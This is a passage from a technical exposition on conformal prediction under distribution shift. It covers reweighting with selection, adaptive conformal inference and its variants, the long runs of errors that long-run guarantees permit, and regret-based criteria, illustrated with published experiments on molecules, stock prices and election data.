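The operator can instead refuse unfamiliar inputs and claim coverage only for the rest. Laghuvarapu and colleagues do this with kernel mean matching, which finds weights without estimating a likelihood ratio. It represents each input by a list of features and weights the calibration cases so that their weighted average matches the average of the new inputs. The kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs, makes the comparison sensitive to the whole distribution, not just the mean of each feature. No calibration weight may exceed 30. The new inputs get no weights,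 so the method can't use the usual check, which returns the full prediction set when a new input's share of the total weight is too large.

A selection step decides which inputs to refuse. It gives each new input a value between 0 and 1, which determines how much that input counts in the average that the weighted calibration cases are meant to match. The method chooses these values and the calibration weights together to make the match as close as possible, while keeping the average of the values at or above 0.5. Inputs that the calibration cases can't match tend to get values near 0. The method refuses inputs with values below 0.2, computes new calibration weights to match the rest, and sets one threshold for all of them.

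This selection is relative to the batch. Because the values must average at least 0.5, the method always accepts more than 37.5% of a batch, even if nothing in it resembles the calibration data. It may also refuse familiar inputs, since the objective doesn't reward keeping more than the required minimum. The features come from the last hidden layer of the prediction model, so an unfamiliar input can pass if the model represents it much like a familiar one. The method also needs a whole batch of new inputs at once, so it doesn't suit a system that has to decide case by case.

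Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested the method on five collections of molecules, predicting properties such as toxicity. They used the 15% of molecules farthest from each collection's center as the shifted test set and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives coverage at a 90% target. The selection figures include only the accepted molecules.

| Collection | Ordinary conformal | Logistic-regression weights | Kernel mean matching | With selection | Share accepted |
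|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 69.8% | 89.8% | 88.5% | 88.3% | 71% |
| Tox21 | 58.6% | 93.1% | 84.7% | 89.2% | 58% |
| BBB-Martins | 43.9% | 46.7% | 71.9% | 68.5% | 60% |
| hERG | 91.2% | 91.0% | 88.3% | 89.9% | 77% |
| HIV | 68.4% | 99.7% | 78.7% | 88.0% | 62% |

With selection, coverage came within about two points of the target on four collections. Part of this improvement may come from leaving out the most difficult molecules. On BBB-Martins, which had only 305 calibration molecules, coverage for the accepted molecules was still more than 20 points below the target, so an operator relying on selection there would have trusted the predictions too much.

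The logistic-regression weights did well on three collections but failed in opposite directions on the other two. On HIV they gave 99.7% coverage at every target from 50% to 95%, presumably because a few calibration molecules held nearly all the weight and pushed the threshold to the top of the range. On BBB-Martins they barely improved on ordinary conformal prediction.

The theoretical guarantee for kernel mean matching is weak at these sample sizes. Its bound on the coverage error includes a term of (5 + √(½ ln(1/δ))) / √ESS, where ESS is the effective sample size and 1 − δ is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, the effective sample size must reach about 15,500 for this term alone to fall to 5 percentage points, but the largest calibration set in the experiment had 6,169 molecules.

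### Selection can bias the calibration

Refusing some inputs changes the population to which the threshold applies. If the refusal rule is fixed in advance and depends only on the input, the operator can apply the same rule to the calibration cases and drop those it would refuse. The remaining cases are then comparable with the accepted inputs once the usual weights are applied.

A rule for accepting inputs is harder to handle when it changes with earlier decisions. Sale and Ramdas (2025) show this in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* for data that have not otherwise shifted. Suppose a system becomes stricter after accepting many inputs. The earlier inputs helped determine the current rule but the new input did not, so the earlier inputs and the new one are no longer exchangeable, even if they all pass the current rule. Sale and Ramdas found that several existing ways of choosing calibration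 cases lose coverage for this reason.

One way to restore the guarantee for accepted inputs is to keep only the calibration cases that every earlier rule would have treated in the same way as the new input, but this may leave very few cases. In a simulation with 30 observations and a target miscoverage of 40%, about 17.7% of the resulting intervals were infinite, which is equivalent to a prediction set containing every possible label.

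### Testing each input directly

The system can test for unfamiliar inputs separately, without estimating weights. The operator chooses a measure of strangeness, such as the distance to the nearest training examples, and computes it for 99 old inputs that played no part in training. The system refuses a new input if it is stranger than all 99. An input from the old population has at most a 1% chance of being refused, by the same rank argument as for the conformal threshold.

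The test needs neither correct answers nor a sample of new inputs, so it could flag the first infant to arrive at the hospital. But the 1% limit applies only to false alarms. Calibrating on old inputs can't guarantee how many unfamiliar inputs the test will catch, which depends on the measure of strangeness. The test also can't replace the weights, because a hard case that was rare but present in the old data may not look strange.

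### What holds for refused inputs, and what deferral costs

Refusing an input guarantees only that the system does not act on it. A prediction set that includes every possible answer contains the right one by definition, and an input refused before the threshold is computed has no coverage guarantee. If the system accepts 60% of inputs and acts wrongly on at most 10% of them, it acts wrongly on at most 6% of all inputs. If people then get 20% of the refused cases wrong, that adds another 8%, for a total of up to 14%. Conformal calibration does not limit the errors people make, and cases that are unfamiliar to the model may be difficult for people too.

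Full sets also count as covered, so they can raise the average enough to hide errors on other inputs. In the example with two hard calibration cases, every hard input gets a full set. Up to about 19% of easy inputs could then go uncovered while overall coverage stays above 90%. This would happen only if both hard calibration scores were unusually low, but it would matter because the system acts only on easy inputs.

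A full set doesn't help the person who receives a deferred case, because it rules nothing out. By contrast, when the robot in the kitchen asks whether to use the plastic or the metal bowl, it has already narrowed the choice to two. In the half-and-half deployment, the system would pass on at least half of its inputs with a full set. If nearly all inputs were unfamiliar, the operator would be paying for a model that just forwards them.

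When similar cases are scarce, labeling a few more can help a great deal. Three more hard cases would bring the total to five and make the threshold finite. It would still be at least as high as the highest hard score at first, so the sets might remain large. With ten hard cases, one of them could lie above the threshold. The hospital would have to collect and label infant scans, because it can't measure how well the model does on infants using adult data, however much it has.

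## How does adaptive conformal inference move the threshold after each error?

Reweighting needs old cases that resemble the new ones, and some knowledge of how the mix has changed. An operator who learns the correct answer after each decision needs neither, because they can move the threshold in response to errors. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the standard rule for doing this, known as ACI. It works under any kind of shift, including changes in the relation between inputs and answers, but its guarantee covers only the average over a long stretch of cases, not the next case.

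### The update

ACI leaves the target error rate α alone and adjusts a second number, the working level α_t, which replaces α in the calibration formula for case t. Write err_t = 1 if the prediction set for case t misses the correct answer and err_t = 0 if it contains it. Then

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the values that Gibbs and Candès used, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005. One miss cancels nine successes, so the level holds steady when one case in ten is a miss.

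Suppose there are 999 calibration scores and the level starts at 0.1, which puts the threshold at the 900th smallest score. The first case is a miss, so the level drops to 0.0955 and the threshold rises to the 905th score. A second miss lowers the level to 0.0910 and raises the threshold to the 909th score. Two successes then raise the level to 0.0920 and lower the threshold to the 908th score.

The level can leave the range from 0 to 1. At or below 0, the system returns the full set, which can't miss. At or above 1, it returns the empty set, which always misses.

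### Adding up the updates

Let E_T be the number of misses in the first T cases. Adding up all T updates gives α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(αT − E_T), or

E_T − αT = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / γ.

The working level is therefore the starting level minus γ times the running count of excess errors. As long as the level stays within fixed limits, the excess does too.

The level falls only after a miss, and a miss is impossible while the level is at or below 0. Each fall therefore starts from above 0 and is smaller than γ, so the level never drops below −γ. In the same way, it rises only after a success, which is impossible at or above 1, so it never exceeds 1 + γ. Putting these limits into the equation gives

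−(1 − α_1 + γ)/γ ≤ E_T − αT ≤ (α_1 + γ)/γ.

Gibbs and Candès prove that the error rate over T cases differs from α, in either direction, by at most (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ)/(γT), which is 181/T for α = α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. The 181 comes from the limit on too few errors. To fall about 180 errors short, the system would have to cover 1,800 cases in a row, which would raise the level from 0.1 to 1. The limit on too many errors is tighter, because errors can exceed αT by at most 0.105/0.005 = 21. Over the first 1,000 cases, that allows at most 121 errors, or 12.1%, while the two-sided bound would allow 28.1%. Over 10,000 cases, the limit is 10.2%.

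The proof uses only arithmetic and the fact that a full set contains the correct answer. It holds even if the cases depend on one another, someone has just replaced the model, or an adversary picks each case after seeing the threshold. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, point out that without assumptions about the data, only trivial methods that return infinitely large sets can guarantee coverage for each individual case. The ACI bound also doesn't restrict how errors are spread over time, so the excess errors can arrive together.

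In the running example, the share of hard cases jumped from 10% to 50% and the miss rate from 10% to 30%. Suppose the miss rate stays at three times the working level under the new mix. To bring the miss rate back to 10%, the level must fall from 0.1 to 0.033, which by the equation above takes (0.1 − 0.033)/0.005, or about 13 excess errors. Each case closes, on average, 1.5% of the remaining gap between the miss rate and 10%, so the miss rate falls to about 14% after 100 cases and 11% after 200. ACI does this without any information about the cause of the shift, and it doesn't separate easy cases from hard ones. If both groups' miss rates shrink in proportion, the system ends up missing about 2% of easy cases and 18% of hard ones.

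### Nested sets are enough

The proof doesn't depend on how the system builds its sets for levels between 0 and 1. Hallberg Szabadváry (2024), in *Nothing Conformal about Adaptive Conformal Inference*, observes that even random sets would satisfy the bound. His example is a predictor that flips a biased coin to choose between the empty set and the full set. This predictor has exactly the right error rate at every level, even though its sets give no information about the answer.

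He therefore argues that the sets must also be nested, meaning that a lower level never produces a smaller set. Many ordinary models meet this requirement without conformal calibration. A regression model's own prediction intervals are nested, and so are the sets a classifier produces by listing every answer whose probability exceeds the level.

Whether conformal sets are still worth using with ACI depends on the data. In simulations with two abrupt changes, conformal intervals and standard least-squares intervals both had error rates of about 16% when the level was fixed at 10%. ACI brought both down to 10.2%. The least-squares version ran about eleven times faster, but 3% of its intervals were infinite, compared with 0.7% of the conformal ones. When Hallberg Szabadváry trained models on white wines and tested them on red, the conformal method instead produced infinite intervals more often,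 in 696 of 1,000 runs compared with 8 for the uncalibrated method. The uncalibrated intervals happened to be too wide from the start, so ACI rarely had to widen them.

### Adjusting a deferral threshold directly

So far err_t has counted every miss of the prediction set. Under the set rule this includes misses in deferred cases, so the operator needs the correct answers for those cases too. Under the scalar rule, a cutoff on a confidence value, only wrong actions count as errors. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, showed that an update like ACI's can control such decisions without prediction sets.

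To apply adaptive conformal inference here, the operator computes the cutoff with α_t in place of α, and sets err_t = 1 only if the system acts and is wrong. With 99 calibration cases, a level of 0.1 allows at most nine wrong answers that pass the cutoff. After one wrong action, the level falls to 0.0955, and the cutoff rises until at most eight wrong answers pass. Below a level of 0.01, no cutoff meets the limit, so the system always defers.

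The proof of the upper bound still works. A system that defers can't act wrongly, so the level again stays above −γ, and the number of wrong actions in T cases is at most αT + 21. The proof of the lower bound fails because a system that always acts is not always wrong. The level keeps rising as long as the model is right, and after 10,000 correct actions it would be 5.1. If every action after that were wrong, it would take more than 900 of them to bring the level back to 1.

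A cap solves this problem:

α_{t+1} = min(1, α_t + γ(α − err_t)).

The cap can only make the level lower than the plain update would. Adding up the updates now gives an inequality, α_{T+1} ≤ α_1 + γ(αT − E_T), and rearranging it gives

E_T ≤ αT + (α_1 − α_{T+1})/γ ≤ αT + (α_1 + γ)/γ.

The limit of 21 excess errors is unchanged. The number of errors no longer has a lower bound, but a deferral system doesn't need one. If a model is wrong in only 2% of cases, the system should let it act on every case.

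The argument works for any cap at or above the starting level. If the system already acts on everything at a level of 0.3, a cap of 0.3 is better than a cap of 1, because letting the level rise further only delays the response to a shift. A floor is dangerous, however. If the operator keeps the level above 0.02 so that the system never stops acting altogether, the model could be wrong every time it acts, for as long as it runs. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani similarly warn that modifying ACI so that it never returns an infinite set removes the guarantee.

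Lekeufack and colleagues prove a more general bound that also covers systems that can't become safe at once, such as a moving robot that may need several steps to get out of someone's way. If the most cautious setting takes K steps to bring the average loss within the target, the excess is at most α_1/γ + K, provided that this setting corresponds to a level of 0. This bound is again 21 for K = 1, and it is 30 for K = 10. The loss can be any number between 0 and 1, and it need not fall steadily as the system becomes more cautious, but a safe setting has to exist. The bound may not apply if the loss includes harm caused by deferring, for example when nobody is available to take over.

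In one simulation, a robot crosses a busy area among recorded pedestrians, and the update adjusts how strongly its planner avoids people. At every step size tested, the robot arrived sooner than one that planned around ACI prediction sets. With a step size near zero, however, it collided with people because the planner hardly adjusted before the crossing was over. A long-run bound is therefore of little use when the run is too short for the rule to respond.

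The scalar version also has the same weakness as the acted-and-wrong rate. Every deferral counts as a success and raises the level, so nine deferrals offset one wrong action. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that the chance of being right when the model does answer is more useful in practice. An operator could try to control this chance by updating the level only when the system acts. The same sum then limits wrong actions to α times the number of actions, plus 21. But if the level ever falls so low that the system always defers, the level stops updating and the system defers forever. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) instead addresses the error rate among answers by drawing each decision rule at random from a fixed collection and learning from partial feedback which rules to favor.

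### Stock prices and election night

Gibbs and Candès first tested ACI on the volatility of stock prices, measured by the squared daily return. They refitted a standard forecasting model every day on the last 1,250 trading days, about five years, and took the calibration scores from the same window. They compared ACI with a method that was identical except for a level fixed at 0.1. Both methods relied on recent data, so any difference between them comes from the moving level.

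Gibbs and Candès computed coverage over windows of 500 trading days. They tested 12 stocks and indices, but the main text shows only four, selected because the fixed method clearly failed on them. These four therefore can't show how often a fixed level fails, but ACI also performed well on the other eight. For comparison, they simulated independent errors with a probability of 10%. The average of 500 such errors has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. On the four selected stocks, ACI's coverage stayed within the range expected from independent errors, while the fixed method's coverage moved far from 90%, most visibly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. An average over 500 days can hide short bursts of errors, so the experiment provides little evidence about coverage within a given week or month.

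The choice of score also affected coverage. The main experiment divided each forecasting error by the predicted volatility, which keeps the scores on a similar scale in calm and turbulent markets. Without this division, ACI's coverage fluctuated much more. A larger step size can partly compensate, but ACI has less to correct if the score already accounts for most of the shift.

The second dataset contains the votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 US counties in 2020. *The Washington Post* had used a conformal method to forecast such totals on election night. Eastern counties tend to report before western ones, and rural counties before urban ones. Gibbs and Candès imitated the east-to-west order by sorting the counties by time zone and shuffling them within each zone. Over windows of 300 counties, the fixed method's coverage dropped sharply when the time zone changed, while ACI's stayed near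 90%. Both experiments supplied the correct answer after every prediction, which many deployed systems can't do.

### Choosing the step size

A larger step tightens the bound on excess errors but can make the prediction sets less useful. The bound allows 101 excess errors with a step of 0.001 and only 3 with a step of 0.05. With γ = 1, however, a single error takes the level from 0.1 to −0.8, and the system then returns nine full sets in a row before the level is back at 0.1. The long-run error rate is fine, but whether the system returns a useful set depends almost entirely on when it last made an error.

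Large steps also make the threshold fluctuate when nothing has changed. If the true miss rate equals the working level, each case on average closes a fraction γ of the gap between the working level and its target, but chance errors keep pushing the level away, with a standard deviation of about √(γα(1−α)/2). For γ = 0.005, the standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points, and a gap takes 200 cases to shrink to 37% of its size. For γ = 0.05, the standard deviation is almost 5 points, and the same reduction takes only 20 cases.

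Gibbs and Candès analyze this trade-off for a fixed model in an environment that switches between hidden states. Let D be the average change, from one case to the next, in the level that would give exactly the target miss rate. They show that the mean squared difference between the true miss rate and α is at most

L · [(1 + γ)D/γ + γ/2],

where L measures how strongly the miss rate reacts to the level. The best step under this bound is γ = √(2D). A step of 0.005 fits an ideal level that moves by a little over one percentage point per thousand cases, and ten times as much movement calls for a step about three times as large. Since an operator rarely knows D, the formula is a rough guide at best. Gibbs and Candès themselves settled on 0.005 because the level then stayed fairly stable and still followed the shifts they saw.

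If the step size γ is too large, ACI can produce many infinite intervals. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani ran it with γ = 0.1 on forecasts of Amazon's stock price from four different models. Coverage was almost exactly 90% for all four, but for two of them more than half of the intervals were infinite.

### Moving the threshold itself

ACI moves the threshold indirectly, by changing which percentile of the old scores it uses. Near the top of the list, a small change in the level can move the threshold a long way, or to infinity. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani instead adjust the threshold q_t directly:

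q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α).

Here η is a step size in the units of the scores, and the system no longer needs to keep old scores. If all scores lie between −b and b and the threshold starts at 0, the long-run error rate differs from α by at most (b + η)/(ηT). The operator needs to know b to compute this bound, but not to run the rule. ACI's bound doesn't require b, because ACI adjusts a level on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the scores are.

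On the Amazon data, direct tracking with a large step also covered about 90%, and every interval was finite. Finite intervals are more useful, but direct tracking protects less against long runs of misses. After a run of misses, ACI soon outputs the full set, which always contains the true value, so the run ends. Direct tracking can keep missing until its threshold passes the highest possible score.

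The same paper adds two terms to direct tracking, following PID control, a standard engineering scheme that corrects a system using its current error, its accumulated error and a forecast of its future error. Direct tracking handles the current error. The term for accumulated error is a function of the total excess errors, E_t − αt, and becomes infinite once this total passes a limit c·h(t), where h grows more slowly than t. The prediction set then includes every possible outcome, which keeps the error rate within (c·h(T) + 1)/T of α, even for unbounded scores. In a test on Google's stock price with a deliberately small step, adding this term raised coverage from 81.7% to 89.7% for one of the four forecasting models.

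The third term is a second model that predicts the next threshold from patterns in past scores. The long-run guarantee holds no matter how badly this model predicts. During the winter wave of 2020–21, the official 80% forecast intervals for COVID-19 deaths in California missed in 8 of 10 weeks. The full PID method missed in 3 of those weeks, because its second model could learn from errors in other states. When the scores have no pattern, the second model only adds noise, and it made coverage less stable in some of the stock-price tests.

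### Shrinking the steps

With a fixed step, the threshold never settles. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* that, even for independent data from one unchanging distribution and a fixed model, direct tracking with a fixed step keeps returning to thresholds that cover nothing and to thresholds that cover everything. This happens because a long enough streak of successes or misses eventually occurs by chance and moves the threshold to one extreme or the other.

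The same update can use a step that shrinks over time, for instance η_t = t^(−0.6). If the distribution is stable, the threshold then converges to the correct value, and for continuous scores the coverage of each new case approaches 90%. The long-run guarantee still holds for arbitrary data, but it is weaker. For scores between 0 and B, the error rate is within (B + η_1)/(η_T · T) of the target. With B = 1 and 10,000 cases, this bound is 5 percentage points for the shrinking step and 0.2 points for a fixed step of 0.05. By then the shrinking step is only 0.004, so the threshold would respond slowly to a new shift. The operator can reset the step to a larger value when a shift seems likely, and the guarantee still holds if resets are rare and the steps don't shrink too fast between them.

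Experiments compared the two kinds of step on electricity demand and on ImageNet photographs in random order. The shrinking step gave much steadier coverage at each moment, as estimated on separate data. Yet coverage averaged over the last 1,000 cases varied less with the fixed step, because it overcorrects after a few chance misses by returning very large sets, which evens out the average. An operator who monitors only a moving average of errors could therefore prefer the less stable method.

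### Revising the old scores

Even when the level is well chosen, the calibration scores may be out of date. After an abrupt change, a model that keeps learning from new data makes large errors for a while. These errors stay in the calibration set and keep the intervals wide after the model has recovered. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) recomputes all the scores in a recent window whenever a new case arrives. Each old case's new score is the error the current model would make on that case if it had been trained without it.

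The update of α_t and the long-run guarantee stay the same, since the proof holds however the sets are constructed, provided the method returns the full set at low levels and the empty set at high ones. Jun and Ohn state this convention backwards. An implementation that followed their text literally would lose the guarantee, because the level would keep falling after it dropped below 0.

In a simulation where the relation between inputs and answers changed abruptly, ordinary ACI covered 95.5% of cases at a 90% target. With the same type of regression model, recomputing the scores brought coverage to 90.5% and made the intervals 30% narrower. In a second simulation, it made them 19% narrower. Recomputing is practical only for models such as kernel ridge regression, where a formula gives the leave-one-out errors without refitting. Most other models would need retraining once for each old case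 in the window every time a new case arrived.

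## How many errors in a row does a long-run guarantee allow?

Some runs of errors are normal even when nothing has shifted. If the data are exchangeable and the operator adds every new score to the calibration set, each new score is equally likely to take any rank among all scores so far, whatever order the earlier ones arrived in. An error on one case therefore doesn't change the chance of an error on the next. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) proves a general form of this result for continuous scores, using a random choice between neighboring ranks to make the miss rate exactly α. At α = 0.1, errors behave like independent events, each with a 10% probability.

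In 10,000 cases, the expected number of runs of at least k errors is then about 9,000 × 0.1^k, which is nine for k = 3, 0.9 for k = 4 and 0.09 for k = 5. The longest run is usually three or four errors, and it reaches five in fewer than one deployment in ten. If the miss rate were 30% throughout, as in the running example after the shift, the longest run would be about seven.

### The longest run under ACI

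ACI permits much longer runs. With γ = 0.005 and α = 0.1, each error lowers the working level by 0.0045, and another error is possible as long as the level is above 0. Starting from 0.1, the level is 0.001 after 22 errors, so a 23rd can follow before the system returns the full set. In general, the longest run from a level a is a/(γ(1−α)), rounded up. A small calibration set shortens the run slightly. With 99 calibration scores, the prediction set is full at any level below 0.01, so the run ends after 21 errors.

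The run of errors can be longer if the system has recently done well. After 1,800 decisions without an error, the level has risen from 0.1 to 1, and 223 errors in a row are possible. The error rate over all 2,023 decisions would be 11%, which looks harmless.

| Step size γ | Longest run from level 0.1 | From level 0.2 | From level 1 | Error-free cases needed to go from 0.1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
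| 0.001 | 112 | 223 | 1,112 | 9,000 |
| 0.005 | 23 | 45 | 223 | 1,800 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 5 | 23 | 180 |

A level of 1 is an extreme case, because the sets shrink as the level rises, which normally makes misses more common. But ACI could realistically reach a level of 0.2. In the running example, a threshold calibrated at 10% misses only 5% of easy cases. If all the traffic became easy and the miss rate stayed at half the working level, ACI would settle at a level of about 0.2. A sudden failure could then cause 45 errors in a row.

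Runs this long require the model to fail on almost every case. Even if it missed 90% of cases regardless of the level, the chance of missing all of the next 23 would be only 9%. A change in the mix of easy and hard cases won't make the model fail that often, but a new tax law might if every question in the queue concerned a deduction the law changed.

Under the set rule, some of these misses lead to deferrals instead of wrong actions, especially as the level falls and the sets grow. Under the scalar rule, every error in the run is a wrong action. Without a cap, 1,134 errors in a row can follow 10,000 error-free decisions. A cap of 1 reduces this to 223, a cap of 0.3 to 67 and a cap of 0.1 to 23.

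A cap at the starting level also limits errors that aren't consecutive. The sum used for the long-run bound shows that any stretch of m cases then contains fewer than αm + 21 errors. In 100 consecutive cases, the limit is 30 errors, whereas ACI with a cap of 1 could be wrong in all 100. The drawback of the lower cap is that the system can never act more freely than its original calibration allowed, even if the traffic becomes easier.

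Direct tracking with steps that shrink as t^(−0.6) can also produce long runs of misses. After 10,000 cases, a miss raises the threshold by only about 0.0036. If the threshold is 0.5 at that point and the new scores are all close to 1, the system will miss about 140 times in a row before its sets contain the right answer again.

### Meeting the average without any information

Hallberg Szabadváry's coin-flipping predictor achieves the right error rate with useless sets, and so can a fixed schedule. At α = 0.1, a method could return the full set nine times, then the empty set once, and repeat. It would miss exactly one case in ten without using the data, and under the set rule it would always defer. The scalar rule can be met in a similar way. If a model that is wrong 30% of the time acts on only every third case, regardless of its confidence, it meets a 10% target for its acted-and-wrong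 rate, although 30% of its actions are wrong.

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, therefore use a stricter criterion. They look at coverage given the past, which is the probability that the next set will contain the correct answer, given everything seen so far. For each case they take the distance between this probability and the target, and then add up the expected distances:

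regret = Σ E| P(case t is covered, given the past) − (1 − α) |.

The absolute value prevents errors in one direction from canceling errors in the other. In the scheme with nine full sets and one empty one, coverage given the past is 100% nine times and 0% once. These values differ from 90% by 10 points nine times and by 90 points once, an average of 18 points, even though average coverage is exactly 90%.

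Liang and colleagues prove that the distance between average coverage and the target is at most regret divided by the number of cases, so low regret implies good average coverage. They also show that the converse is false, since for any α up to one half, a method using only empty and full sets can have exactly the right average coverage and a regret of at least α per case.

They count the method's own random numbers as part of the past. Otherwise, the coin-flipping predictor would have zero regret, because before each toss its chance of coverage is exactly 90%.

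A lower bound on coverage given the past limits the chance of a long run of errors. If this coverage is exactly 90% for every case, whatever happened before, the errors are independent and the longest run in 10,000 cases is again about four. If it is always at least 70%, the chance that the next k cases are all errors is at most 0.3^k, or about 0.2% for five cases.

Low regret does not guarantee similar error rates on easy and hard cases. The miss probability is an average over the possible next inputs, so a method with zero regret may still miss 5% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones. An operator also can't observe this probability directly, because each sequence of past data occurs only once and is followed by a single hit or miss. Estimating it requires assumptions, for example that neighboring cases come from similar distributions.

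Liang and colleagues assume that the cases are independent and that the score functions come from separate data. If the distribution of scores changes abruptly N times in T cases, no method that sets its threshold from past scores can guarantee a regret much below √((N+1)T). With nine changes in 10,000 cases, this is about 316, or an average gap of about three percentage points, up to a constant factor. Their method detects the changes and recalibrates, which achieves this rate up to a logarithmic factor.

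### Guarantees over shorter stretches

ACI can meet its target by overcorrecting, so that misses and unnecessarily large sets balance out. Gibbs and Candès (2023) acknowledge this criticism in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* and credit it to Bastani and colleagues. They propose a version of ACI that should follow the right level more closely.

Their method, DtACI, runs several copies of ACI with different step sizes, from 0.001 to 0.128 in the experiments, and uses a weighted average of their levels. After each case, it works out the highest level at which the set would still have contained the correct answer, and penalizes each copy by how far its own level was from that one. At α = 0.1, the penalty per unit of distance is nine times as large for a level that was too high as for one that was too low. Copies with large penalties lose weight,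 but the method keeps spreading a little weight evenly over all copies, so one that has done badly for a long time can regain influence soon after conditions change.

Gibbs and Candès tested this in a simulation in which the data jumped back and forth by small amounts, then large ones, then small ones again. DtACI soon switched to larger steps when the jumps grew. AgACI, an earlier method that gives old and recent performance similar weight, was slow to increase its steps and never reduced them in the last phase. When the data were stable, AgACI was slightly more accurate, because DtACI always gives some weight to large steps.

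For any interval of a chosen length, the theoretical guarantee bounds how far DtACI's average penalty can exceed that of the ideal levels. The bound is tighter when the ideal level moves less or the interval is longer, but it isn't very informative over short intervals. For 500 cases without any shift, the bound is about 0.7, while a method that always returned the empty set would exceed the ideal penalty by only about 0.4. The theorem also requires one copy to have a step size above 1, which the experiments didn't include.

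Even a much tighter bound might not guarantee useful sets, because the penalty for too much caution is small. On stable data, the penalty for always returning the full set is only 0.005 above the ideal. DtACI's bound could rule out this behavior only over an interval of more than ten million cases. Converting the penalty into coverage also requires the miss rate to change smoothly with the level. With the constant settings that Gibbs and Candès recommend, DtACI loses its exact long-run guarantee, although they found the deviation too small to matter in their examples.

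A strongly adaptive method from Bhatnagar and colleagues (2023) bounds this kind of penalty over intervals of every length at once. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) point out in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that such a bound does not by itself imply coverage.

In 2022, Bastani and colleagues proposed a different method, which aims for a long-run miss rate of 10% separately among the cases that received each threshold. This excludes the scheme of full and empty sets, because every empty set is a miss. The method can also control the miss rate within groups, such as easy and hard cases. However, it chooses thresholds by their record over the whole history, and it adapted poorly to shifts in Gibbs and Candès's simulations.

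Separate guarantees for each group don't shorten the runs either. If an operator ran one copy of ACI for easy cases and another for hard ones, each copy could make 23 errors in a row starting from a level of 0.1. If the two kinds of case were mixed together, the system could make 46 errors in a row.

### At most one error in ten

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Error-Quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series*, prove a direct limit on errors within a short window. Their method modifies direct tracking so that the size of the move depends on how far the score was from the threshold. If s_t is the score of the correct answer, the update is

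q_{t+1} = q_t + η [err_t − α + (s_t − q_t) · f′(s_t − q_t)],

where f is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and f′ is its slope. After a bad miss, the threshold usually rises more than after a narrow one. For extremely large misses the extra term shrinks again, so that a single outlier can't move the threshold too far.

Let N be 1/α rounded down, and suppose all scores lie between 0 and B. If the step size η is above 2NB and the slope of f is small enough, then by the theorem any N consecutive cases contain at most one error. At α = 0.1, N is 10, so any ten consecutive cases contain at most one error, whatever the data.

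The method achieves this through its required step size. At α = 0.1, η must be above 20B. An error raises the threshold by at least 0.9η, which is more than 18B. No score can exceed B, so the next set is full. Each covered case then lowers the threshold by a little over 2B, so the threshold takes nine cases to return to the range of possible scores. All nine sets are full, so the system defers nine times under the set rule.

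If the case after those nine is covered, the threshold drops by more than 2B again, which takes it below zero, and the proof resets it to zero. At zero, the set contains only answers with a perfect score, so the next case is almost certain to be a miss, and nine more full sets follow. With the S-shaped curve that Wu and colleagues use for f, the threshold then returns to zero. Under the conditions of the theorem, their method becomes the uninformative scheme of nine full sets and one nearly empty one. One line of the proof also drops a factor of η, so the slope of f must be smaller than stated when η is above 1.

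The theorem doesn't apply to the experiments, which used much smaller steps and steeper curves, but the method did well in them. On Amazon's stock price with a simple autoregressive model, it covered 89.5% of cases with an average interval width of 17.1, while ordinary direct tracking covered 89.9% with a width of 19.1. On Google's stock price, it covered 89.7% with a width of 20.0, while direct tracking covered 90.7% with a width of 33.8. These results support the method as a practical improvement, but they aren't evidence for the limit of one error in ten.

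Any method that guarantees no further error in the next nine cases has the same drawback. It must return a full set in all nine, because on arbitrary data only a full set is certain to contain the correct answer.

An operator can enforce this limit more simply by keeping an ordinary threshold and deferring on the next nine cases after each wrong action. If the system would otherwise act wrongly in 10% of cases, these pauses take up 9 of every 19 cases, and the acted-and-wrong rate falls to about 5%. If it would act wrongly in only 2% of cases, the pauses take up about 15% of cases. Unlike the method in the theorem, this rule keeps an informative threshold between pauses. It requires the operator to learn of each error before the next decision.

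### What a tight average costs when nothing shifts

Keeping the average error rate close to its target can make coverage worse on stable data. After T independent cases, the number of errors typically differs from αT by √(α(1−α)T), which is 30 for 10,000 cases at α = 0.1. With γ = 0.005, ACI never makes more than 21 errors above αT. A perfectly calibrated method would exceed that limit at some point in nearly half of 10,000-case deployments. ACI stays within it by adjusting the level even after chance errors, which require no adjustment.

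Gui and colleagues work out how much such interference is unavoidable. They require that after any number of cases T, the error rate differ from α by at most κT^(−β), where κ is a constant. The number of errors may then differ from αT by at most κT^(1−β). This limit is constant when β = 1, as with ACI, and grows like √T when β = 1/2, as chance deviations do.

They then compare each method with an ideal one that uses the true distribution and always has exactly 90% coverage given the past. They measure the difference as the expected number of cases in which only one of the two methods' sets contains the correct answer. If both methods use a threshold on the same score, this number equals the regret that Liang and colleagues define.

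For independent data from a fixed distribution, the smallest cost that a method can guarantee grows like

T^max(1/2, β).

Even without a limit on the average, the penalty grows like √T because the method has to learn the threshold from past cases. A limit with β up to 1/2 therefore does not change this growth rate. Above 1/2, the limit forces the method to intervene so often that the penalty grows like T^β. At β = 1, the penalty is proportional to the number of cases, so coverage given the past never settles at the target.

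On stable data with γ = 0.005, ACI's working level typically differs from the target by about 0.012 (1.2 percentage points), which adds up to a total deviation of about 120 over 10,000 cases. For ordinary conformal prediction with a growing calibration set, the total is about 48. Over a million cases, the totals are about 12,000 and 480.

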